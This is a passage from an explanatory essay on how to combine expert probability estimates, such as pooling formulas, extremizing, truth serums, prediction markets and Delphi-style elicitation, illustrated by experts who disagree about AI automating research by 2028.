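If he doesn't know her prior, he has to consider how probable her report would be under each prior she might have had. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to have begun at 20% or 40%. Someone who began at 40% needs only weak evidence to reach 60%, and weak evidence is common. Suppose that person has a 36% chance of reporting 60% if the claim is true and a 16% chance if it is false, compared with 30% and 5% for someone who began at 20%. Averaging the two cases gives 33% and 10.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, so he should move to 28%. This is less than halfway from 22%, his estimate if he knew she began at 40%, to 43%, his estimate if he knew she began at 20%, because her report also raises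 the chance that she began at 40% from 50% to 70%.

She could remove this uncertainty by telling him her starting estimate. Pettigrew and Weisberg observe that people do this in ordinary conversation when they say they used to think one thing and now think another. The evidence behind such a change is often too hard to put into words, so people describe the change instead. But she may not remember her starting estimate well, especially if she never wrote it down.

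The professor might not want to divide out the researcher's prior completely. Pettigrew and Weisberg borrow a distinction between a "database expert", who has more evidence, and an "analyst expert", who is better at interpreting it. Her 40% prior is useful to him too if she reached it by understanding the public material better than he did, but he should divide it out if she reached it because she liked her employer's blog posts.

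### When the evidence overlaps

Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a person who is 70% confident, based on recent polls, that a party has majority support. She then meets a rational stranger who is 80% confident. If the stranger has seen the same polls and some others, she should move to 80%. If he has seen entirely different polls, she should go above 80%, to about 90% if both were at 50% before seeing any polls.

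To handle overlap, the listener has to count the shared evidence once:

combined odds = prior odds × (one ratio × the other ratio) ÷ ratio of the shared evidence

Suppose the researcher and the professor both watched a public demonstration that was twice as likely if the claim about 2028 is true as if it is false. Her ratio of 6 is then 2 × 3, and his ratio of 1/2 is 2 × 1/4. Counted once, the demonstration and their other evidence multiply the prior odds by 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5, which gives odds of 3/8, or 27%. Treating the two ratios as independent would count the demonstration twice and give 43%.

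Overlap can also mean the professor should move further. If she had seen all of his failures as well as the unreleased model, her 60% would already reflect them, and he should adopt it. If he stopped at 43%, he would count the failures twice. So before he decides how far to move, he needs to ask which evidence they share and whether it supports a higher or lower estimate.

AI experts who talk to the same insiders may be passing on the same evidence, so their estimates shouldn't be treated as independent. Suppose three commentators each raise their estimate from 20% to 60% after hearing about an unreleased model, which multiplies their odds by 6. If they had three independent sources, a professor who starts at 11% should multiply his own odds by 6 three times, which takes him to 96%. If one engineer told all three the same story, the professor should multiply by 6 only once, which takes him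 to 43%. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent peers less weight, for instance by treating five of them as three independent ones, but they leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations in general.

The same error occurs when experts have already updated on each other. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, a person at 80% hears from two independent peers at 60% and moves to 90%. If the peers had talked to each other first, each would say 69%. Combining both of those figures with her own in the same way would take her to 95%, which is too high because each figure already includes the other peer's opinion.

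Two people can also share all their data and still read it independently. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists with the same weather data, who know that it supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that it supports 60%, and so puts the chance of rain at 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that they read the data correctly, but this raises the chance of rain only to 58%. However many colleagues agreed, the forecast could never pass 60%. The same limit applies to AI experts who have all studied the same published benchmarks, because their agreement is evidence only about what those benchmarks show, which may not be very much.

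An information cascade is an extreme form of overlap, in which people who speak in turn rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have said. Suppose AI experts each start at 50% on a claim and have private evidence with a likelihood ratio of either 2 or 1/2. They announce in turn only whether they find the claim likely or unlikely, and anyone at exactly 50% goes with their own evidence. If the first two say "likely", their answers give the third a combined likelihood ratio of 4. Even if her own evidence points the other way, her odds are 4 × 1/2 = 2, so she says "likely" too, as does everyone after her, whatever their own evidence.

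Twenty such statements contain no more evidence than the first two, which justify a credence of 80%. A listener who treated all twenty as independent would reach odds of about a million to one. If the claim is false, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two experts are both wrong and everyone else follows them.

The cascade would not start if the experts gave numbers. The third expert would say 67% if her evidence counted against the claim and 89% if it counted in favour. Anyone who knew what she had already heard could divide that out and recover her private evidence, just as the professor divides out the researcher's prior.

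People seem to be bad at allowing for dependence between opinions. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people undervalue independent opinions when they conflict, yet put some trust in agreement that arises only because the opinions depend on one another. People can therefore be more confident in their less accurate judgements.

### How people use advice in experiments

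Psychologists have measured how far people move when they hear someone else's estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, together with another student's answer, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv calculated the weight of advice as

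(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The average weight was 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have been 0.44 on average. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

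Later studies have mostly confirmed the discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

These averages may not describe a typical person. The decision researchers Soll and Larrick warned that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes. For example, if people split the difference 60% of the time and ignored the advice otherwise, the mean weight would be 0.3. In Yaniv's data, 58% of the weights were about 0.3 or less and 22% were about 0.7 or more.

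The students lost little accuracy by giving the advice too little weight. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8 after they saw the advice. Giving it 0.17 more weight on every question would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly.

This is less reassuring for AI experts. If the researcher and the professor each moved 27% of the way, he would stop at 24% and she at 47%. Their combined evidence supports 43%, so he should move 65% of the way and she 35%. They also resemble the participants in Yaniv's second experiment who discounted advice most. The better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer but only 0.17 to advice far from it. A distant estimate may mean that the adviser made a mistake. But if she is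 competent and began near the listener's estimate, it also implies that she has stronger evidence, so he should be especially reluctant to discount it.

More advisers do not necessarily solve the problem. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether they hear two, four or eight. This would be sensible if the advisers all relied on the same source, but it wastes much of the information when they are independent.

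It is still unclear why people favour their own estimates. Yaniv's explanation is that they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's, which fits experts with impressionistic evidence well. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation against the idea that people think too highly of themselves, and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates. The professor could therefore write down both likelihood ratios as if they belonged to strangers.

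Discounting other people's estimates may also be a sensible habit that looks like a mistake in experiments. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants also live in a world where trusting too much can be very harmful. Advisers in experiments usually have no reason to mislead anyone, but people talking about their employer's AI sometimes do.

Advice helps only if it contains information that the listener lacks. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer made up the advice by shifting the participant's own answer by 15 to 75 years in either direction, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Similarly, Minson et al. (2011) found that long-term dance partners who both overestimated their performance scores did not become more accurate by working together. Colleagues at an AI company who are all impressed by the same model may be in the same position.

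### What an expert can say without revealing the evidence

Minson et al. also found that partners moved further toward each other's estimates, and became more accurate, when they asked about the basis of those estimates than when they explained their own. It helps to ask before giving one's own figure. *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, a 2026 article listed under Soll's name in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, notes that people who seek advice sometimes undermine the adviser's independence by stating their preliminary conclusion first.

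The researcher can't answer every question about her months with the model, but she can say that she was at 20% before they began and is at 60% now, which means her odds rose by a factor of 6. She can also say separately how strongly she thinks the evidence from those months favoured the claim. If she calls it "slightly encouraging", that doesn't fit so large a change, and she may have moved for some other reason, such as her colleagues' enthusiasm.

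She can usually list the evidence she has in common with others, including public demonstrations, published tests and conversations with people the professor also knows. If a source's name is confidential, a trusted third person could compare their lists and report only how many sources appear on both. She can also estimate how much of her update came from the shared evidence. If she attributes a factor of 2 in her update to a demonstration that also contributed a factor of 2 to his, he knows to stop at 27%.

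Finally, she can tell him what would change her mind. Suppose she says she would drop from 60% to 40% if the next public model could not reproduce a published research result without help. That implies a likelihood ratio of 4/9 for the failure, and he can check whether he would weigh it the same way long before they learn the answer about 2028. If she cannot think of any result that would lower her estimate, he should suspect that her months with the model did not shape it much. If she would have given the same number whatever she had seen, that number has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stay at 11%.

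## How should the estimates of many experts be combined?

A government that wants one probability for the claim about 2028 needs a formula, which statisticians call a pool, to combine the estimates of a hundred experts, because it cannot have them reconstruct one another's priors and work out which evidence they share. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) critiques the many formulas that had already been proposed and includes an annotated bibliography. The choice of formula still depends on what the experts know and how much of that knowledge they share.

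### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. With equal weights, the researcher's 60% and the professor's 11% give 36%. The weights can favour better judges if test questions have shown which experts those are.

For each possible outcome, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, which for two experts is the square root of their product. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the geometric mean is √(0.6 × 0.111) = 0.258 for "true" and √(0.4 × 0.889) = 0.596 for "false". Dividing 0.258 by the sum of the two means gives a combined probability of 30% for "true".

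For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√(3/2 × 1/8) = 0.43, or 30%

With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can change the probability of one outcome depending on how the others are grouped. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, Rodrigo and Stefan each give a 50% chance of no rain. Rodrigo thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and Stefan thinks the reverse. If we pool over "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50%. If we pool over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", it rises to 51.5%.

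Neither 36% nor 30% matches the 43% that the joint evidence supports. We can see why by splitting each expert's odds into the prior and the private evidence:

√((1/4 × 6) × (1/4 × 1/2)) = 1/4 × √(6 × 1/2) = 1/4 × 1.73

The geometric mean correctly counts the prior of 1/4 once, but it takes the square root of the combined evidence. The researcher's ratio of 6 and the professor's ratio of 1/2 should together multiply the prior odds by 3, but the formula multiplies the odds by 1.73. In effect, it averages the two bodies of evidence when it should add them.

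The linear pool has a similar fault, though it doesn't split up so neatly. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a proof that when experts share a prior, a weighted average that counts all of them cannot in general give the Bayesian answer. The 1,000 equally likely worlds from the proof of Aumann's theorem show how both pools go wrong:

| What the two experts saw | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Share true |
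|---|---|---|---|
| She was impressed, he saw failures | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| She was impressed, he saw no failures | 43% | 41% | 67% |
| She was not impressed, he saw failures | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| She was not impressed, he saw no failures | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both experts are perfectly calibrated over these worlds, but the pooled estimates stay too close to the shared prior of 20% whenever the joint evidence clearly supports a higher or lower figure.

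Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend a different formula for experts with separate private evidence. Their multiplicative pool multiplies the experts' probabilities and then corrects for what they all knew at the start. For *n* experts who share a prior, the version for a yes-or-no question is

pooled odds = product of the experts' odds ÷ (prior odds)^(*n*−1)

which gives 3/2 × 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 3/4, or 43%. This is the rule the professor used to update on the researcher's estimate, extended to any number of people. It also has the same weakness, because someone has to know the prior and be confident that the evidence doesn't overlap.

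Dietrich and List favour the logarithmic pool when experts have all studied the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. They think the linear pool is hard to justify as a way of finding the truth but can be justified as a fair procedure, for instance when a committee needs a compromise that gives every member a say.

### Why no pool has every desirable property

Statisticians often choose between pools by listing properties that a good one should have. Four of these matter most for AI forecasts:

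| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the experts agree about everything, the pool agrees with them | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome | Yes | No | No |
| New evidence that everyone sees has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | Only if it simply rules out some possibilities |
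| One expert's private evidence has the same effect if she learns it before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | No | No | Yes |

Elkin and Pettigrew explain why no pool can have even the first three properties. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have the first two. But a linear pool has the third only if it gives one expert all the weight.

An example illustrates the third property. Suppose the company releases the researcher's model, and it passes a public test that is twice as likely to be passed if the claim about 2028 is true. The odds double for both experts, so the researcher goes from 60% to 75% and the professor from 11% to 20%. The average of their new estimates is 47.5%. But averaging their original estimates gives 36%, and doubling those odds gives 52%. The logarithmic pool gives 46% in either order. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally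 Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, it is the only formula that gives the same result in either order.

Dietrich and List point out that if a pool lacks this property, someone who controls a piece of information could manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose it. An AI company that knew a government was about to average its advisers' estimates could release a test result a week earlier or later, depending on which figure it preferred.

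Elkin and Pettigrew are not convinced that this counts against averaging, because new evidence can also show who is the better judge. Suppose the chance of passing the test was 60% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Before the test, the researcher should have given a pass a probability of 48%, and the professor 33%. The researcher predicted the result better, so she arguably deserves more weight afterwards. If we raise her weight from 50% to 59%, in proportion to these probabilities, the average of the new estimates becomes 52%, the same as if we had averaged first, so on this view the mistake was to keep the weights fixed.

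The second property also protects against manipulation. With a logarithmic pool, an official could slightly change the combined probability of "no rain" by splitting "rain" into two kinds, and could do the same with scenarios for AI progress. A linear pool prevents this because the combined probability of one scenario doesn't depend on how the others are divided.

The first property is wrong when experts have separate evidence. If several people each move from a much lower prior to 90% for different reasons, the group has grounds for an estimate above 90%.

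The choice of pool can also depend on how the result will be scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* considers a forecaster who is paid according to a scoring rule and hires experts to help. For each such rule, a matching pool maximizes her worst-case profit. The linear pool matches a rule based on squared error, and the logarithmic pool matches one based on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Maximizing worst-case profit does not, however, establish what the experts' combined evidence supports.

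### Pushing the pooled estimate further out

Suppose two experts start at 50%, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Any kind of averaging gives 70%, but each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so together they support odds of 49/9, or a probability of about 84%.

Extremizing corrects for this by moving a pooled probability further from the middle. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

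extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

For the two experts at 70%, *a* = 2 gives the correct 84%. If they had both seen the same evidence, the correct value would be *a* = 1, which leaves the estimate at 70%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology (2024)* illustrates the point with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip. Each has seen one earlier flip, which landed heads, so each says 67%. If they saw the same flip, 67% is still right. If they saw different flips, the correct answer is 75%. Squaring the odds would give 80%, which is too high because the earlier flips are evidence only about the coin's bias, and even someone who knew the bias exactly would remain unsure about tomorrow's flip.

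Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why averages of real forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities cannot go above 100% or below 0%. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster's random error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by many, so the errors pull the average down. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on how many forecasts fall on each side of it.

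The other reason also affects the median. A careful forecaster knows she has only some of the available information, so she makes her estimate less extreme. That is right for her own estimate, but if a hundred forecasters all say 60% and each has different information, someone who had all of it could be much more confident.

Baron and colleagues tested this on the first year of a large tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast international events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. For each two-option question, they divided the forecasters into experts and non-experts by their self-rated expertise. They then looked for the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score, a measure of squared error.

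| | Best value of *a* | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less extremizing than the mean, and the experts, who presumably each had more of the relevant information, needed less than the non-experts. After extremizing, the non-experts were slightly more accurate than the experts. These scores somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. But they chose only one number, so this probably accounts for a small part of the gain.

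In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found similar benefits with more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events. Their formula takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power, and it beat several widely used alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best power lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Within that range, a pooled estimate of 70% could become anything from 73% to 97%.

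*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that extremizing adds a number, *a*, that the person combining the forecasts can choose freely. That freedom is especially risky with AI, because nobody has a large set of resolved questions about automated research for estimating *a*. Using a value from geopolitics would assume that the information AI experts have overlaps about as much as the information volunteers use to forecast foreign elections. It probably overlaps more, since many AI experts rely on the same benchmarks, demonstrations and insiders.

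Extremizing makes the combined estimate less accurate when experts share evidence. If the two experts at 70% both relied on one demonstration, raising their estimate to 84% increases the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.23. If their evidence had been independent, the same change would have reduced the expected error by the same amount. Extremizing also reduces accuracy when experts are already overconfident or share a bias. If everyone with early access to a model is too easily impressed, an extremized pool of their opinions will be further from the truth than a plain average.

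The result also depends on which point the estimate is moved away from. The usual formula moves it away from 50%. In the running example, this would square the pooled odds of 0.43 and lower the estimate from 30% to 16%, when it should rise to 43%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for moving forecasts away from the base rate instead. If we treat the shared prior of 20% as the base rate, the experts' evidence has multiplied the odds by 1.73, and squaring that factor gives the correct factor of 3.

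The same paper shows that the average sometimes should be less extreme. Its method moved the average closer to the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It did so much more often when forecasts fell on both sides of that rate. This could easily happen with the researcher and the professor. If he had been at 5% instead of 11%, the average would have been 33%, but their combined evidence would have supported only 24%.

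### Asking experts what others will say

All these formulas require a guess about how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Another approach is to ask each expert for her own opinion and a prediction of what the others will say. Her prediction reflects what she thinks the whole group knows, which helps to separate that from what only she knows.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that it isn't expect many others to make this mistake. Both groups therefore predict a large vote for Philadelphia, and the correct answer gets more votes than predicted even if it loses.

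To illustrate the method, suppose that hundreds of employees at an AI company have each seen a little of an unreleased model's work, and must judge whether it can complete a month-long research project alone. They all start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it can. If the model can do it, 40% of them will have seen an impressive success, and if it can't, 20% will have seen a misleading one. The employees know these percentages, but not which case they are in.

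1. An employee who saw a success has a likelihood ratio of 40/20, or 2. She moves to 67% and votes yes.
2. An employee who saw no success has a ratio of 60/80, or 3/4. He moves to 43% and votes no.
3. She predicts that 33% will vote yes, which is an average of 40% and 20% weighted by her probabilities. He predicts 29% in the same way.
4. The average prediction is therefore about 30%, whether or not the model can do the project.
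5. If it can, 40% vote yes, which is more than predicted. If it can't, only 20% do, which is fewer.

A majority votes no in both cases, so the company learns nothing from an ordinary vote. It can find the answer by comparing the vote with everyone's predictions of the result. Each prediction is a mixture of the two possible results, so the average prediction must lie between them.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting and about 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. Most of these questions had answers that somebody already knew or could look up. For a forecast about 2028, the method can at best find the answer that today's evidence favours.

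The method also relies on people knowing how others form their opinions. Suppose misleading successes are twice as common as the employees think. Then 40% will vote yes even if the model can't do the project, and the method will produce a seemingly clear "yes". In a dispute between insiders and outsiders, insiders are probably better at predicting the other group's answers, because they have used the public models too. The professor has little idea what people at the company will say about a model he has never seen.

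Prelec had earlier used the same comparison to pay people for honesty. *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a score with two parts. One part rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The other, the "information score", rewards answers that prove more common than predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Here the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In the example, an employee who saw a success can expect an information score of +0.05 if she votes yes and −0.06 if she votes no. One who saw no success can expect +0.01 for voting no and −0.10 for voting yes. Each scores higher by voting honestly, and nobody has to find out whether the model can do the project. This makes the truth serum attractive for collecting impressions, which an employer may never be able to check.

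The proof assumes many respondents who share a prior and whose evidence is independent given the truth. It also assumes that the other respondents answer honestly. If everyone at the company decided to praise the model regardless of what they had seen, the score would no longer give any of them a good reason to be candid.

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed "pivoting", a correction for numerical estimates. Suppose a large group of experts estimate what share of a laboratory's research tasks the next model will be able to do. They have all read a public report that suggests 20%. Their private experience varies but points to 50% on average, and each expert weighs the report and her own experience equally.

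Their average estimate is 35%. This average gives the report far too much weight, because every expert's estimate includes it, whereas each private experience affects only one estimate. With hundreds of independent experiences, the best estimate would be close to 50%.

To predict the average answer, an expert reasons that half of it will come from the report. The other half will come from other people's experience, which she expects to match her own best estimate. Across the group, the average prediction is therefore half of 20% plus half of 35%, or 27.5%. The group's actual average is 7.5 points higher than this. The simplest version of pivoting moves the estimate by the same distance again:

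35% + (35% − 27.5%) = 42.5%

This is deliberately cautious. If we knew the experts gave half the weight to their own experience, we could divide the gap by one half and move 15 points, which gives the full 50%. Their answers provide some evidence of that weight, because with a weight of one half, an expert whose own estimate is 10 points higher than a colleague's should predict a group average 5 points higher.

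In Palley and Soll's studies, pivoting often improved on the plain average. But it assumes that private experience is accurate on average and that people think sensibly about what others know. If an expert expects everyone to agree with her, she will predict that their estimates match her own, leaving no gap for pivoting to correct. If the experts' private impressions are all inflated, pivoting will remove the influence of the more cautious public report and increase the error.

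### What a market price reveals

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. Traders don't have to explain their trades, so the price can reflect hunches as well as statistics, and they have a financial reason to act on what they know.

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments suggest that combining estimates improves accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, separated three ways an aggregation method can do this: reducing bias, reducing noise, and extracting more information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets did all three.

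A market doesn't combine evidence automatically, though. Suppose the researcher and the professor have equal wealth, each bets to make their money grow fastest in the long run, and neither learns anything from the price. The price will then settle at the average of their probabilities, 36%. It can reach 43% only if they treat each other's trades as evidence, which requires the same decoding as an exchange of estimates. Even perfect decoding may fail when the evidence matters only in combination, as with the two fair coins.

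The price also doesn't show why people traded. A rise from 30 to 40 cents could mean that an insider has seen a remarkable result, or that a wealthy enthusiast has bought a lot of contracts. Markets may even discourage people from explaining their trades, because one trader's gain is another's loss. A trader with good evidence has a motive to keep it to herself until she has bought all she wants. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) compared forecasters who worked alone, in teams and in prediction markets.

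Forecasts about AI in 2028 raise further problems. The researcher's employer would probably forbid her to trade on its secrets. A contract also ties up money until the end of 2028. Someone who believes the probability is 60% and can buy at 55 cents expects to gain only 9% over two years, which may be less than a savings account pays. Finally, a judge has to decide whether an AI system trained its successor "with no human doing any of the research", so traders are partly betting on how the judge will interpret those words.

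### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute faced the same difficulty when it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about the overall speed of progress. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. Nobody will be able to measure objectively which scenario came true, so it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at that time.

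*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The institute agreed and changed the wording, which now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario.

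The average share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ a great deal from the share she thinks most likely. Suppose she thinks that rapid progress is 20% likely, that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10% will choose it if it doesn't. Her average expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. If the institute scores her answer by squared error, she should say 26%, and if it scores by absolute error, she should say 10%. Neither answer is her probability of rapid progress, and nobody can work that out from her answer without knowing how reliable she thinks the panel is. The experts' real probabilities therefore can't be recovered from the published 23%.

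The panelists may not all have answered the same question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the description of the scenarios was more than three pages long. A member of the research team defended the design on the grounds that the institute could eventually score the answers and that the panel as a whole would judge better than any one expert. Those are good reasons to ask for predicted votes, but they don't justify leaving out the direct question, because the truth serum and pivoting both need each person's own opinion to compare with the prediction.

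### When one number hides two camps

Even when a question is worded correctly, the average answer can be misleading. If ten experts give a claim a 5% probability and ten give it 85%, the average is 45%, which none of them believes. The median is no safer. If eleven experts say 5% and ten say 85%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 85% if one expert moves from the lower estimate to the higher one.

An official who trusts both camps equally may be right to act on 45% if she has to decide today. But if the camps disagree mainly about whether models can choose good research questions, and a test next year will settle this, she may do better to wait, because the result will move her estimate close to 5% or 85%. If all twenty experts had said 45% because they saw the outcome as a matter of luck, the average would be the same, but she might learn very little from the test.

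Real panels contain both disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in their forecasts to each. The share of experts who hold a view can also overstate the evidence for it if they all rely on the same source.

One alternative is to pool the estimates into a range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods that keep every probability between the lowest and the highest, so the researcher and the professor would jointly hold a range of 11% to 60%. This shows the disagreement and has more of the desirable properties than any single number. But the range can still leave out the best answer. If two experts each reach 70% on independent evidence, their range is exactly 70%, though their combined evidence supports 84%.

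## How do structured elicitation methods handle reasons that cannot be stated?

The pooling formulas take experts' estimates as given, but those estimates depend partly on how someone collects them. Structured elicitation is questioning experts by a fixed procedure designed to reduce known errors of judgement. In three such procedures, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF, experts give private estimates, learn what the others think, and then revise. Revising is easier when the others can explain their reasons, but the researcher in the example mostly can't.

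### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed Delphi in the 1950s to give experts the benefits of a group without the social pressures of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version:

1. Each expert privately lists the issues that matter, and a facilitator turns the lists into a questionnaire.
2. The experts answer with numbers, without learning who gave which answer.
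3. The facilitator tells them the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers.
4. Experts outside the quartiles may have to give anonymous reasons for their estimates.
5. Everyone revises, and the rounds continue until the answers settle, usually by the third. The mean or median of the last round is the group's estimate.

Suppose five experts put the probability of the claim about 2028 at 5%, 11%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The quartiles are 11% and 20%, so the facilitator asks the expert at 5% and the researcher at 60% for their reasons. The researcher can write only that she has spent months with an unreleased model and is impressed by it. Defending a number without explaining it is uncomfortable even under a code name, so she may drop to 25% in the next round. The panel's mean would then fall from 22% to 15%, and the experts would seem to be converging even though nobody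 had learned anything.

The median would be 15% in both rounds, because it doesn't depend on how far above the middle her estimate is. That protects the panel from wild guesses, but it also discards most of what she could contribute from her months with the model.

Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts disagree for fundamental reasons. They also tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, since people may give the same estimate on different grounds. This would also help the researcher, who would no longer have to justify herself while the experts near the middle stayed silent.

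### IDEA

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") as a Delphi-like procedure that lets experts talk to one another. The experts first study the question and answer it alone. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers and leads a discussion, online or in person, about what the question means and why the answers differ. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

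To estimate a quantity, the facilitator asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first keeps experts from fixing on their best guess and adding a little on each side.

People choose different confidence levels, so the facilitator rescales their ranges before comparing them. Suppose the researcher estimates how many of 20 research tasks a model can complete. Her limits are 4 and 13, her best guess is 7, and she is 60% confident in the range. To turn this into an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each limit by 80/60:

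lower limit = 7 − (7 − 4) × 80/60 = 3

upper limit = 7 + (13 − 7) × 80/60 = 15

For the probability of a single event, such as the claim about 2028, the facilitator asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates. Hanea and colleagues concede that the lowest and highest are hard to define, because the event will either happen or not, and no later observation can show that the right probability was between 40% and 75%. They ask for them mainly to make people think harder about the best estimate.

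IDEA works better than classical Delphi for an expert who can give an estimate but not a reason for it. The researcher can listen to the professor's failures, say that her impression hasn't changed, and privately repeat her 60%, which will count exactly as much as anyone else's estimate. The others cannot tell whether she has strong tacit evidence or is merely stubborn, and her confidence won't help them decide. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which describes using IDEA to predict whether scientific findings will replicate, notes that more confident people are on average no more accurate.

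### SHELF

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which produces one probability distribution for the group. The experts read a summary of the evidence, and each privately gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles for the unknown quantity. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows the curves to everyone, and asks why they differ. The experts then try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. For a yes-or-no claim, the result is a single probability.

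Of the three procedures, SHELF leaves the most room for using an unexplained number. An impartial observer who heard the researcher say 60% could treat it as data, as the professor did when he worked out her likelihood ratio. If the group accepts that both experts started at 20% and that their evidence doesn't overlap, the observer should arrive at 43%. When the experts' evidence is independent, the observer's estimate can also be higher or lower than every expert's, whereas a median or plain average always stays within their range.

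But the group has to do this reasoning in conversation. A fluent professor with a list of failures may convince everyone that the observer would side with him. Hanea and colleagues object that when a group reaches consensus through discussion, outsiders can't verify or reproduce the weight it gave to each person, and the members may become overconfident or fall into groupthink. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that people are most likely to be right to change their opinions after such a discussion if the group is varied and protects minority opinions. A SHELF facilitator could protect the researcher by asking what the observer would make of her 60% before anyone criticizes it.

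### How much of the gain depends on reasons?

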